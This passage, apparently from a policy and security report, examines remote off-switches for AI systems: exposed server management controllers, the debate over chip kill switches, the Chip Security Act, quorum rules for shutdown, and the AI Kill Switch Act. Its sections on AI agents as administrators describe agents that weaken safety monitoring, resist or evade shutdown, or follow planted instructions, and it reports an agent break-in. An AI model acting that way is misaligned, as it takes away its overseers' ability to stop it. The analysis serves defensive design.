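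A flaw in host firmware shows how badly this waiting period can go. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports that researchers from Anthropic and Google had arranged to keep a critical flaw in EDK II, the code most host firmware depends on, private until January 2027. AMI published a fix early, which revealed the flaw to anyone who read the code, months before many manufacturers were likely to deliver the fix. Shared controller firmware such as OpenBMC carries the same risk.

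### Counting exposed controllers then and now

Network World reports that Moore found the exposure worse than in 2013. But if exposure means the number of controllers that strangers can reach, the available counts suggest it has fallen.

| Count | Answering IPMI on the internet | Disclosing a password hash |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, 2013 | 308,000 | 99,000 |
| Lava, May 2026 | 36,872 | 24,650 |
| Moore, main scan, 2026 | 40,634 | 24,129 |
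| Moore, another slide, 2026 | 50,945 | 23,288 |

The methods differ, but a fall of more than 80% in the first column is too large to be only a matter of method. The number of controllers that disclose a hash fell by about three-quarters. Logins through cipher suite 0 have almost disappeared. Rapid7 counted 53,000 controllers at risk in 2013, while Moore's scanner completed such a login on 697. (About 20,000 still list the mode as available, and the earlier count may have included controllers like these.)

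One would expect this pattern if operators had switched off what they could and kept what the standard requires. But the number of known ways into the remaining controllers has grown.

### What scans miss about AI clusters

None of these scans estimates how many AI clusters are vulnerable. A controller's reply may identify the make of the board, but it rarely shows what the server is used for. Moore's team looked for the server behind each of 87,735 controllers and found 2,758, or 3%. Even for those, the address does not show whether the server runs an AI model.

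The largest clusters are also the least likely to appear in an internet scan. NVIDIA's deployment guides put controllers on a separate network, and Cloudflare, which runs data centres in many countries, says it separates its management network as standard practice. When Cloudflare checked with a manufacturer, it still found that some of its controllers had vulnerable firmware, and it had to test and install a patch. A well-run cluster may likewise have thousands of vulnerable controllers even if none are exposed to the internet.

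runZero's internal sample comes closer to this situation, but it consists of customers' corporate networks and does not report GPU servers separately. Network World mentions machines with a million dollars' worth of GPUs whose controllers had no password at all. With Lava's two servers, this shows that expensive AI hardware is not exempt, without giving any indication of how common the problem is.

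For the company with eight servers, the figures for internal networks matter more than those for the internet, because its complaints agent would attack from inside. If its controllers were typical of runZero's sample, two or three of the eight would be open without a password and about four would disclose a hash. But the company probably bought all eight from one manufacturer and set them up the same way, so either all eight are open or none are. An agent that found one open controller on the management network could then expect to control the off-switches of all eight servers. The company can check whether its controllers are open by scanning its management network.

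## Whether a remote off-switch is a backdoor

When the company with eight servers cuts their power through the management controllers, it uses a switch that it bought and controls. A chip that needs a usage licence gives someone else a similar switch, which critics call a backdoor. The word normally means a way into a system that its owner does not know about or has not agreed to, so even a very powerful switch is not necessarily a backdoor.

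### Four tests

A remote off-switch is a backdoor, rather than an ordinary remote control, if the owner doesn't know about it or hasn't agreed to it. How much power it gives an outsider depends on who holds the key and whether the owner can disable it, even if everybody knows it is there.

| Mechanism | Does the owner know? | Has the owner agreed? | Can the owner turn it off? | Who holds the key? |
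|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Usually | Yes, by buying the server | In part, by disabling its network access | The operator |
| Optional monitoring software from the chip maker | Yes | Yes, by installing it | Yes | The operator, though the maker receives the readings |
| Mandatory usage licence | Yes, if the law or contract is public | Only as a condition of having the chip | No | The authorizer |
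| Login key hidden in firmware | Probably not | No | Not by changing the password | Anyone who finds it |

The hidden key is like the one Moore found in a Huawei product, where it gave full administrator access. It is the clearest backdoor in the table. A developer may have left it there for convenience, but an intruder can use it whatever the motive was.

An ordinary management controller is not a backdoor, because the manual describes it and the operator sets its passwords. But security teams often forget it exists, and if it still has its factory password, a stranger can get much the same access as through a backdoor.

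NVIDIA now requires AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, which makes it harder to say whether the software is a backdoor. Providers know about it and can still remove it, but agreeing to it has become a condition of doing business. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or a penalty, so it is unclear what a provider would lose by refusing. The software can only read data, so it is not an off-switch even when it is mandatory.

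The mandatory licence is the difficult case. Suppose the company signs a contract for its next accelerators, which states that they will stop working after a week without renewal. The company knowingly accepts this term, but its agreement means less if the law makes every manufacturer include it, because the only alternative is to do without advanced chips. Somebody who later buys the accelerators second-hand may not know about the term.

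An openly required licence is better described as outside control than as a backdoor. It can still cause harm, because the owner can't turn it off and someone else holds the key.

### China's questions about the H20

In 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, one of the company's chips for Chinese data centres. HotHardware reports this in *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, citing The New York Times. The regulator was in effect asking whether the H20 already had the kind of controls that American lawmakers were then proposing to add to exported chips. The lawmakers proposed location checks, and HotHardware says one plan, led by Representative Bill Foster, would also prevent diverted chips from starting up.

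In August 2025, NVIDIA published a post stating that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company later said that no feature in its GPUs allows NVIDIA or a remote actor to disable them, according to Wccftech, citing Reuters.

The denial is plausible, because NVIDIA would lose customers everywhere if anyone discovered a hidden switch. But a buyer has no good way to confirm it. Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique is enough to detect changes made to a chip between design and production. NVIDIA also writes and signs the firmware for its GPUs, so it could add a control later, although operators would have to install the update.

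NVIDIA's denial also covers only the GPU. An operator can remotely switch off a GPU server, such as NVIDIA's own DGX B300, through its management controller. This doesn't contradict the denial, but a customer who wants to know whether anyone can turn off its AI system remotely needs to ask about the server as well as the chip.

By October 2025 Beijing had barred China's largest technology companies from buying NVIDIA's latest chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales*. The article does not attribute the ban, even partly, to the backdoor questions, so the ban is weak evidence that suspicion alone reduced NVIDIA's sales.

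### NVIDIA's case against built-in controls

NVIDIA's August post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argues that nobody should build such controls in future, giving three reasons and a historical example.

NVIDIA argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers of safeguards so that no one flaw can compromise a system or shut it down. This is the strongest part of NVIDIA's argument, because an authorizer that can halt every licensed chip by withholding renewals is such a point of failure. The post mentions CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use NVIDIA's GPUs, so a mistaken shutdown could do a lot of harm. The main licensing proposals concern data-centre chips, so a shutdown would not stop the scanner itself, but it would stop a hospital service that sends its scans to a model in a data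 centre.

NVIDIA also expects attackers to find any built-in control, and calls such a control "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The history of management controllers supports this. Manufacturers built them for administrators, but for thirteen years researchers have been finding ways for unauthorized people to use them.

The design of a chip's off-switch determines what an attacker could gain from it. An attacker with a stolen key could halt chips that obey a signed shutdown command. If the chips instead need a license to run, the key would only let the attacker keep them running.

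The third reason is that customers would lose trust in American technology. The H20 dispute shows that a chip can arouse suspicion even when its maker says it has no switch. A real switch under American control would give foreign buyers a better reason to buy elsewhere. NVIDIA doesn't estimate how many would, and it has an interest in the answer because it profits from selling abroad.

In the post, NVIDIA accepts some forms of remote control. It says a phone's remote-wipe feature is different from a kill switch in a chip because the feature is optional and the user controls it. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This comparison is useful because a driver could object to the dealer's remote even if it weren't secret.

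NVIDIA objects both to "secret" backdoors and to outside control. Only the second objection applies to proposals that governments and researchers have published, and disclosure alone can't resolve it.

### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed and the government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications strongly but let law enforcement decrypt them through key escrow, in which the government stores a copy of each chip's key. The government split each copy in half between two federal agencies, and investigators would need both halves to read a suspect's communications.

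Security experts and privacy advocates objected that the arrangement would weaken encryption for everyone. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The government later abandoned the programme amid the backlash.

The case is good evidence for NVIDIA's point about trust. People did not want a device with a government key in it, even one with strong encryption. An AI chip with a mandatory licence could meet the same resistance, particularly abroad.

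The Clipper chip is much weaker evidence about the risk from attackers. The programme ended before anyone could learn whether thieves would get hold of the stored keys. The flaw Blaze found also harmed the government more than the user, because it let people escape the control. An equivalent flaw in an AI chip would let it run without a licence, which is a problem for the authorizer but not for the chip's owner.

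Clipper's keys and a licence key also give their holders different powers. Somebody with Clipper's keys could read intercepted messages without the owner noticing. A licence key reveals nothing about a model or its users, but a false shutdown could halt thousands of services, and owners would notice at once. The analogy is therefore better support for the worry about central control of keys than for a prediction of what would go wrong.

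### How far the replies reach

One reply to NVIDIA is that the servers around these chips already have remote power control, which does rebut the claim that a remote off-switch would be new to AI hardware. Data centres have accepted the management controllers that provide this control for more than two decades because they are useful, despite their flaws.

But the operator normally holds the passwords to a controller and can put it on an isolated network or disconnect it. A mandatory licence would remove that choice. Citing controllers to show that off-switches are normal also supports NVIDIA's argument about attackers, because controllers are the best available example of a remote control that was built with good intentions and that outsiders learned to use.

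Another reply is that several parties could share the signing keys, as Petrie and colleagues propose. Sharing them would make it harder for a thief or a rogue official to misuse them, but it wouldn't help against a flaw in the chips' signature check or a failure of the service that delivers renewals.

Splitting a key does not create trust by itself either. Both agencies that held Clipper's keys belonged to the US government. To reassure a foreign customer, the holders would need to include someone the customer trusts, and this can defeat the purpose of the switch. Suppose the US and Malaysian governments each hold a key for chips in Malaysia. If either can renew a licence alone, Malaysia can keep the chips running after the US refuses. If both must sign, the US can still shut the chips down by refusing.

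The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives a narrower reply that covers only location checks. It defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system, a kill switch as remote deactivation, and spyware as software that collects sensitive information without consent. It argues that a location check based on signal delay is none of these, because the software would be open and under the owner's control, it could not detect what a chip was computing, and a chip moved to another country would keep working.

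It also rejects the comparison with Clipper. Location checks need no new hardware and cannot read anyone's data. Companies would run them under a public law, whereas the government kept Clipper's algorithm secret.

Location checks indeed disable nothing, which largely answers the objection about single points of failure. If the servers that measure the delay break down, regulators lose information but every chip keeps running. The claim about the owner's control is less convincing. The suspected smuggler may be the owner, so a check that the owner can switch off works only if somebody investigates when the replies stop. In practice, an honest owner under a mandatory scheme could switch the check off only if it was ready to explain why.

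Easier export approval may also answer the objection about trust. The action fund argues that without a way to track chips, the United States has to choose between restricting exports broadly and tolerating smuggling. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. A cloud company in Malaysia might well accept a location check if it made export approval easier. Buyers in countries that the United States wants to exclude would gain nothing, but the policy isn't meant to keep their trust.

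None of this supports the case for a mandatory usage licence, which does stop chips. A person can support location checks and agree with NVIDIA about kill switches without contradiction, as the action fund does.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks on exported chips. Its first version came closer to an off-switch than the later one. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defence bill.

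| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | A mechanism that verifies their location | A mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion |
| Deadline after the Act becomes law | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Mandatory if the Secretary of Commerce finds them appropriate | At the Secretary's discretion |
| Disabling or limiting chips | The Secretary must study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work | The Act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch |
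| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden US competitiveness, among other conditions |

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the study in the original bill could lead to chips with a kill switch or deliberately reduced performance. That was a fair reading, because the Senate text required the Secretary to examine methods "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then to mandate any additional mechanism that seemed appropriate.

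The June text drops that phrase and gives companies more ways to comply. On-site audits count as a security mechanism, as do regular declarations by a trusted American company that it still controls all the chips, so data centres without an internet connection can comply. The text does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that would need physical changes to a chip. It also does not direct the Secretary to apply the rules to chips inside the United States or to products not designed or marketed for AI data centres, so the scanners and games consoles in NVIDIA's post would probably be exempt.

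The action fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, which goes further than the text. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the Act may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality. The clause names kill switches and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, and also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

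But the clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from building a kill switch voluntarily. Read literally, it also means only that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require one, so someone could argue that the Secretary may still choose to. Explicitly prohibiting the Secretary from requiring a kill switch would remove that doubt.

The action fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but both texts would allow the Secretary to verify the location of exported chips, keep a record of where each one is and who is using it, and require companies to supply the information. The Secretary might never use these powers, but a foreign customer deciding whether to trust the system would have reason to consider them.

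NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. The action fund quotes NVIDIA as saying elsewhere that location verification through software is "technically feasible to develop". NVIDIA's decision in November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence abroad weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, although the company has not shown how well its location check works against a determined smuggler.

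In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version in March, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the vote was 42 to 0 and that this version made neither location tracking nor remote shutdown compulsory.

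The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, and that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers without endorsing it. Support grew that month amid scrutiny of NVIDIA's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised texts of this and other chip bills.

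*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by Eastland, cites unnamed people who said that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final defence bill. They said his was the last approval needed and that the chip bills had changed little. Eastland writes that the Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good, but leaders had not yet released the final text.

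## Who inside an organisation may use the channel

The Chip Security Act covers what outsiders may learn about a chip or do to it, but not who inside the company that runs the chip may switch it off. On the company's eight servers, anyone whose login to the management controllers has enough privileges can do so, and the same login usually allows monitoring and updates.

The company should treat monitoring, updating and disabling as separate rights, because the right people for one are often the wrong people for another.

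### Who should hold each right

More people should have the right to monitor than any other right. Engineers on every shift need to read temperatures, power draw and event logs, as does the program that collects these readings from all eight controllers. But that program is a good target because it has to keep its password in a usable form and always has a session open. Moore found that some controllers accept commands that an intruder inserts into a live session. If the program logs in as an administrator, the intruder gains an administrator's powers. The monitoring right should therefore allow only reading.

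The fewest people should have permission to update, because anyone who can replace a controller's firmware also controls the off-switch. One engineer should prepare each update and another should approve it. Neither needs this permission between updates, so the company can grant it for a few hours at a time.

Permission to switch a server off should go to people who can respond within minutes at any hour. For a small company, that might mean five people who take turns on call. At least one of them should have no stake in the complaints agent, since people whose work a shutdown would interrupt have a reason to delay it. Switching a server back on should require a separate permission, because it can restart whatever the shutdown was meant to stop.

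### What IPMI's privilege levels allow

IPMI can't express this division, because each of its four privilege levels includes all the privileges of the levels below it. The table lists some of the functions that Moore found written into controller firmware at each level.

| Level, from lowest to highest | Functions assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Callback | The host's text console, on 19 of 22 product lines |
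| User | Sensor readings; on some servers with AMD processors, changes to the processor's power and heat limits |
| Operator | Host power, on 24 of 25 product lines; choice of startup disk, on 25 of 26; clearing the event log |
| Administrator | Accounts, firmware updates and most of the manufacturers' own commands |

An on-call engineer who only has to cut the power would need an Operator account. With that account, the engineer could also boot the server into a different operating system, which is closer to updating than to disabling, and then erase the event log. The engineer could also switch the server back on, because IPMI treats power on and power off as one function.

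The lower levels also allow some control. The console lets its user type as well as read. A host password normally protects the console, but if an engineer has forgotten to log out, the next person to connect may get that engineer's session. On AMD servers from six manufacturers, an account meant for reading sensors may be able to slow the processor.

The company could get around these limits with a gateway, a separate computer between the staff and the controllers. The gateway would hold the controllers' passwords, check what each person may do, and pass on only permitted commands. It could let an engineer switch a server off but not on. The controllers would have to refuse connections from anywhere else. The company would also have to filter the internal channel between each host and its controller, because an agent with root on the host can often use that channel to gain administrator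 rights on the controller and bypass the gateway.

### The federal rules

NSA (2023) and CISA published the main official US guidance, *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*, in June 2023. Any organisation can follow it, and Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes much of it. The guidance advises administrators to replace default passwords as soon as possible, use individual accounts where the controller supports them, and put controllers on a separate virtual network that only a few machines can reach. It also advises them to check for updates monthly or quarterly and to secure unused controllers, since someone may connect one by accident.

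The same month, CISA issued BOD 23-02, a directive that binds federal civilian agencies. It covers management interfaces reachable from the public internet, including those on servers, routers and firewalls. Within 14 days of discovering one, an agency must either move it to an internal network, preferably an isolated one, or put it behind a separate system that controls access. CISA prefers the separate system, which is the same idea as the company's gateway. It is particularly useful for management controllers, because a stranger who can't get past the gateway can't exploit a flaw in the controller's own login.

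The security company Censys examined more than 50 federal organisations and found hundreds of devices to which the directive applied, according to The CyberWire's *Dealing with exposed management interfaces* (2023). The directive has no rule on which employees may log in once an interface is off the internet. It also doesn't apply to national security systems, to the web portals that cloud providers' customers use to manage their services, or to private companies such as the one in the example.

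CISA promised to review the directive within two years. The directive was still on CISA's list in August 2025, and newer orders seem to have added to it rather than replaced it. In February 2026, CISA ordered agencies to remove network equipment that manufacturers no longer support (Help Net Security, *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, 2026). That order covers devices such as firewalls and switches, so it could affect the network around a controller more than the controller itself.

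BOD 26-04, a directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, changes how quickly agencies must fix flaws. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, it revokes two older directives, but not BOD 23-02. Agencies must fix a flaw within three days, and check whether an intruder has already used it, when the device is publicly exposed and attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, can automate the attack and would gain total control.

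The AMI flaw in CISA's catalogue would probably meet these conditions on a controller exposed to the internet. An agency that relied on the quarterly checks in the 2023 advice could miss the deadline by weeks. The same controller on an isolated network would not be publicly exposed, so the agency would have more time to test the patch.

### Passwords and logs

Individual accounts are harder to manage on controllers than on ordinary computers. According to the NSA and CISA guidance, most controllers don't connect to the systems companies use to manage employees' accounts. If five engineers each have an account on all eight controllers, the company has 40 accounts to maintain and must delete eight of them when one engineer leaves. A data centre with 10,000 servers would need software to do this. With a gateway, the company could remove the engineer's access in one place.

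Administrators sometimes update a controller's firmware without changing its factory password. In data from corporate networks and the internet, Moore found 694 HPE controllers still using their factory passwords, at 84 organisations. At least 269 of them had the last firmware that HPE released for that generation. Most were in blade servers, which administrators often set up through a shared enclosure instead of one at a time. Moore found almost none in newer generations, but tried only all-digit factory passwords, so others could have gone unnoticed.

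The company also needs a record of who used the channel. An Operator account can clear a controller's event log, so the person who cut the power could erase the evidence. Each controller should therefore send its log to a separate server that the people with disabling and updating rights cannot alter. Supermicro's *Best Practices BMC Security* recommends a firewall that keeps controllers' outgoing traffic, including alerts, within a reserved range of addresses, so the log server should be in that range.

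Even a complete copy of the controller's log can miss an attack, because a stranger who requests a password hash never finishes logging in and the controller may record nothing. The gateway or a network switch can still record the connection attempt.

OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to give CISA their logs after a known or suspected break-in. It replaced a 2021 memo and takes a more risk-based approach, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). PubKGroup reports that the logs must capture users' identities, changes to their privileges and changes to infrastructure. Agencies must keep the logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve. These would be reasonable minimums for the company too, since intruders in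 a controller can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Established rules and proposals

The federal rules mostly govern where a login may come from and how secure it must be. Ideas about how many people must agree to a command, or whether software may give one, are much less well supported.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep controllers off the public internet or behind a separate access system | Binding on US federal civilian agencies; standard advice elsewhere |
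| Replace default passwords and give administrators individual accounts | Official advice |
| Keep searchable logs of users and changes | Binding on US federal agencies, for their systems in general |
| Cut the power automatically when hardware overheats | Established practice |
| Require several key holders to agree | Proposal, for both controllers and usage licences |
| Let fewer people stop a system than restart it | Proposal |
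| Rehearse an emergency power-off through the controllers | Sensible extension of ordinary emergency drills; BOD 23-02 does not require it |
| Limit the controller credentials that AI agents may hold | Proposal |
| Cut the power automatically when an agent misbehaves | Proposal; OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown in software |

### Requiring three of five key holders

Under quorum authorization, several key holders must agree before a command is valid. For example, the company could give a key to each of its five on-call staff, and the gateway would send a power-off command only after three of them had signed it. The controllers can't enforce this rule themselves, because each accepts a command from any single account with enough privilege.

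A thief needs three keys to shut down all eight servers. If the holders lose two keys, the remaining three people can still order a shutdown, but a third loss blocks it. In general, if a command needs *k* of *n* keys, stealing *k* keys lets a thief issue a false command, and losing *n* − *k* + 1 blocks a real one.

Cancelling a stolen key has the same effect as losing it. If the company discovers two thefts and cancels both keys, all three remaining holders have to agree. A key is also unavailable while its holder is asleep.

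Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, each holder has an 80% chance of answering an emergency call in time, and these events are independent.

| Keys needed to stop the servers | Thefts that allow a false shutdown | Lost keys that block a real one | Chance in a year that a thief has enough keys | Chance that too few holders answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 3,100 |
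| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 150 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 17 |

Requiring three keys almost eliminates the risk from theft, but one emergency shutdown in 17 would be late. The theft figures are optimistic because real thefts are rarely independent. If all five people keep their keys in the same password manager, one break-in could expose every key.

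The quorum also does little against insiders. Anyone with access to the server room can pull out the power cables without a key.

### One person to stop, three to restart

The company could instead let any one of the five stop the servers but require three to restart or update them. A thief would then need one key to shut the servers down and three to restart or update them. Losing three keys would block a legitimate restart or update, but only losing all five would block a legitimate shutdown.

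That rule is better for this company because a false shutdown would leave employees without the model for perhaps an afternoon, while a blocked shutdown could result in the loss of its customer database. Updates can wait for three signatures, since even CISA's strictest deadline is three days.

The rule does make sabotage easier. A thief with one key could shut the servers down again after every restart until the company identified and cancelled the stolen key. If the thief could also destroy three other keys, the servers would stay off until the company replaced the keys or someone bypassed the gateway. Encrypted backups of the keys, which Petrie recommends for usage licences, would help here too.

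A hospital that relied on the model for urgent scans might prefer to require two people for a shutdown. Guillotine applies the same principle to its seven administrators, requiring three to approve tighter isolation and five to approve relaxing it. An attacker would need to steal three administrators' credentials to tighten the isolation falsely, while five administrators would have to lose theirs before a real tightening was blocked. Relaxing the isolation falsely would take five stolen credentials, and three lost ones would block a real relaxation.

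### Rehearsing the shutdown

These calculations don't help if the off-switch fails when the company needs it. A password may have expired, or the gateway may depend on a login service that runs on one of the eight servers. Staff are unlikely to notice either problem until they try to cut the power.

The company could test one server during planned maintenance, when its users expect an interruption. The on-call engineer would send the forced power-off command, confirm at the rack's power strip that the server had stopped, and check that the scheduler had not restarted the agent elsewhere. Three key holders would then approve the restart. The company should time each step and hold some drills at night without warning the key holders.

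Testing one server at a time would miss some problems. If the gateway runs on the eighth server, for example, a drill on the third will succeed, but an attempt to stop all eight may fail halfway through. The company would have to switch everything off at least once to be confident that a full shutdown works, preferably before many people depend on the service.

### AI agents as administrators

A company with thousands of servers may want AI agents to look after them, and it has good reason to, especially for updates. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA issued its June directive partly because AI has shortened the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. An agent could find every affected controller and prepare the updates much faster than a person could.

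But an agent with the right to update controllers could replace the firmware on the controller used to shut it down. Even without any hostile aim, an agent told to keep a service running might treat an unexpected power-off as a fault and try to prevent the next one. Somebody could also plant instructions in text the agent reads, such as a support ticket or a log entry. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's safety monitoring.

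Agents can reasonably have the right to monitor, through a read-only account. They can also prepare and test updates, as long as people approve the installation and the agents never see the administrator passwords. An agent could be allowed to switch off a faulty server, but it should not be able to switch off many at once, restart a server that people have stopped, or control the server it runs on.

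Agents should not count towards a quorum either. If three of the five keys belonged to agents running the same model, a thief might obtain all three signatures with one planted instruction instead of having to steal three keys.

These limits concern what the gateway allows. Before a company lets agents administer its hosts as root, it also has to secure the internal channel, or the agents could bypass the gateway.

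### Automatic triggers

A trigger that cuts the power without human approval would solve the problem of unanswered calls. The complaints agent could copy its records in two minutes, which is too fast for a quorum to stop it and much shorter than OpenAI's half-hour limit for responders. The trigger would also work even if a manager were reluctant to interrupt a profitable service.

The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a detector checks each of the eight servers once a minute and is wrong only once in 100,000 checks. At 11,520 checks a day, it would shut down a healthy server about every nine days. Staff would probably disable it within a few months. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but if both misread the same unusual activity, the reduction would be much smaller than multiplying their error rates suggests.

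An automatic trigger also creates another way to cause a false shutdown, because anyone who can make the detector raise an alarm can stop the server. For example, a customer who discovered which phrases set it off could include them in a message.

The company should therefore choose automatic responses according to how much disruption a mistake would cause. A detector could block the complaints agent's credentials immediately, because staff can restore them in seconds and everyone else keeps working. Cutting the power automatically would require stronger evidence, such as an unauthorised change to a controller's firmware, and something other than that controller would have to detect the change and cut the power. Restarting should always require people, as it does in Guillotine.

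## When a government may order a shutdown

The rules for the company's key holders determine who may stop its model when the company wants it stopped, but they don't help if the company would rather keep it running. A government can respond by requiring companies to keep a working off-switch, claiming the power to order a company to use it, or obtaining direct access so that officials can stop a model themselves.

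People call all three a "kill switch", but they differ in who controls the shutdown. Under a duty alone, the company with eight servers would still decide whether to stop its complaints agent. Under a power to order, an official would decide, but the command would still be sent by the company's engineers, who could refuse and risk a fine. With direct access, the official could stop the agent without the engineers, and so could anyone who stole the official's credentials.

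Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch, but the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy asked for the Senate's unanimous consent to advance the bill on 16 September 2026, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it by objecting. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

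The Commerce Department used export controls to issue the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts, but no law required Anthropic to keep an off-switch.

No major bill in Congress would give officials direct access to a developer's machines. The nearest equivalent is a usage licence for chips, with the signing keys held by a government agency, because the agency could stop the chips just by not renewing the licence.

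### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create both a duty and a power to issue orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer it through CISA.

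The bill would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operated such a system, offered it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

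Both thresholds could have odd effects. Suppose training a model took 50 million GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the computing is worth $125 million, and the bill covers the model. If the price later falls to $1.80, the same computing is worth $90 million. If the Secretary uses the current price rather than the price at the time of training, the bill may no longer cover the model, even though it is no safer.

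The revenue test is based on the previous year's revenue, so a model released in June would have none to count. If "system" means a single model, the newest models would be exempt until the following January at the earliest. There is no such gap if it means a whole product line. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and annually after that, and could settle both questions in those rules.

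### What the government could order

The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring the ability to throttle the system, disable a single capability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. As written, then, a company might comply without being able to slow a model down, although Anadolu lists reducing the system's computing power as a requirement and Lieu's office makes a similar claim about throttling.

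Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
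- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Of the bill's triggers, only the one for unintended conduct involving deaths or economic damage requires any harm. The loss-of-control trigger is very broad. Suppose the eight-server company rented its model from a covered developer instead of running its own copies, and a customer's hidden instructions made the complaints agent copy records. The agent would be pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the company intended, so the bill, read literally, would let the Secretary issue an order to the developer because of one hijacked agent at a small firm.

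The main limit is that the action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This would allow the Secretary to suspend the small firm's account but not to stop the model for every customer. However, the Secretary judges what is proportionate before any review. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider their own order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so it could last a week before anyone had reviewed it.

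The developer could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, if it filed within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress. Preserving the weights and telemetry protects evidence that investigators need. It also means that a shutdown under the bill stops only the running copies, so the company could start the model again later.

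The fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is less than even the lower maximum. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the higher maximum would be about 15% of its revenue, and it might pay rather than comply. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to sue.

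An exemption weakens the duty further. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off-switch failed during an emergency might owe no penalty if it repaired the switch three weeks later.

### A switch at any layer

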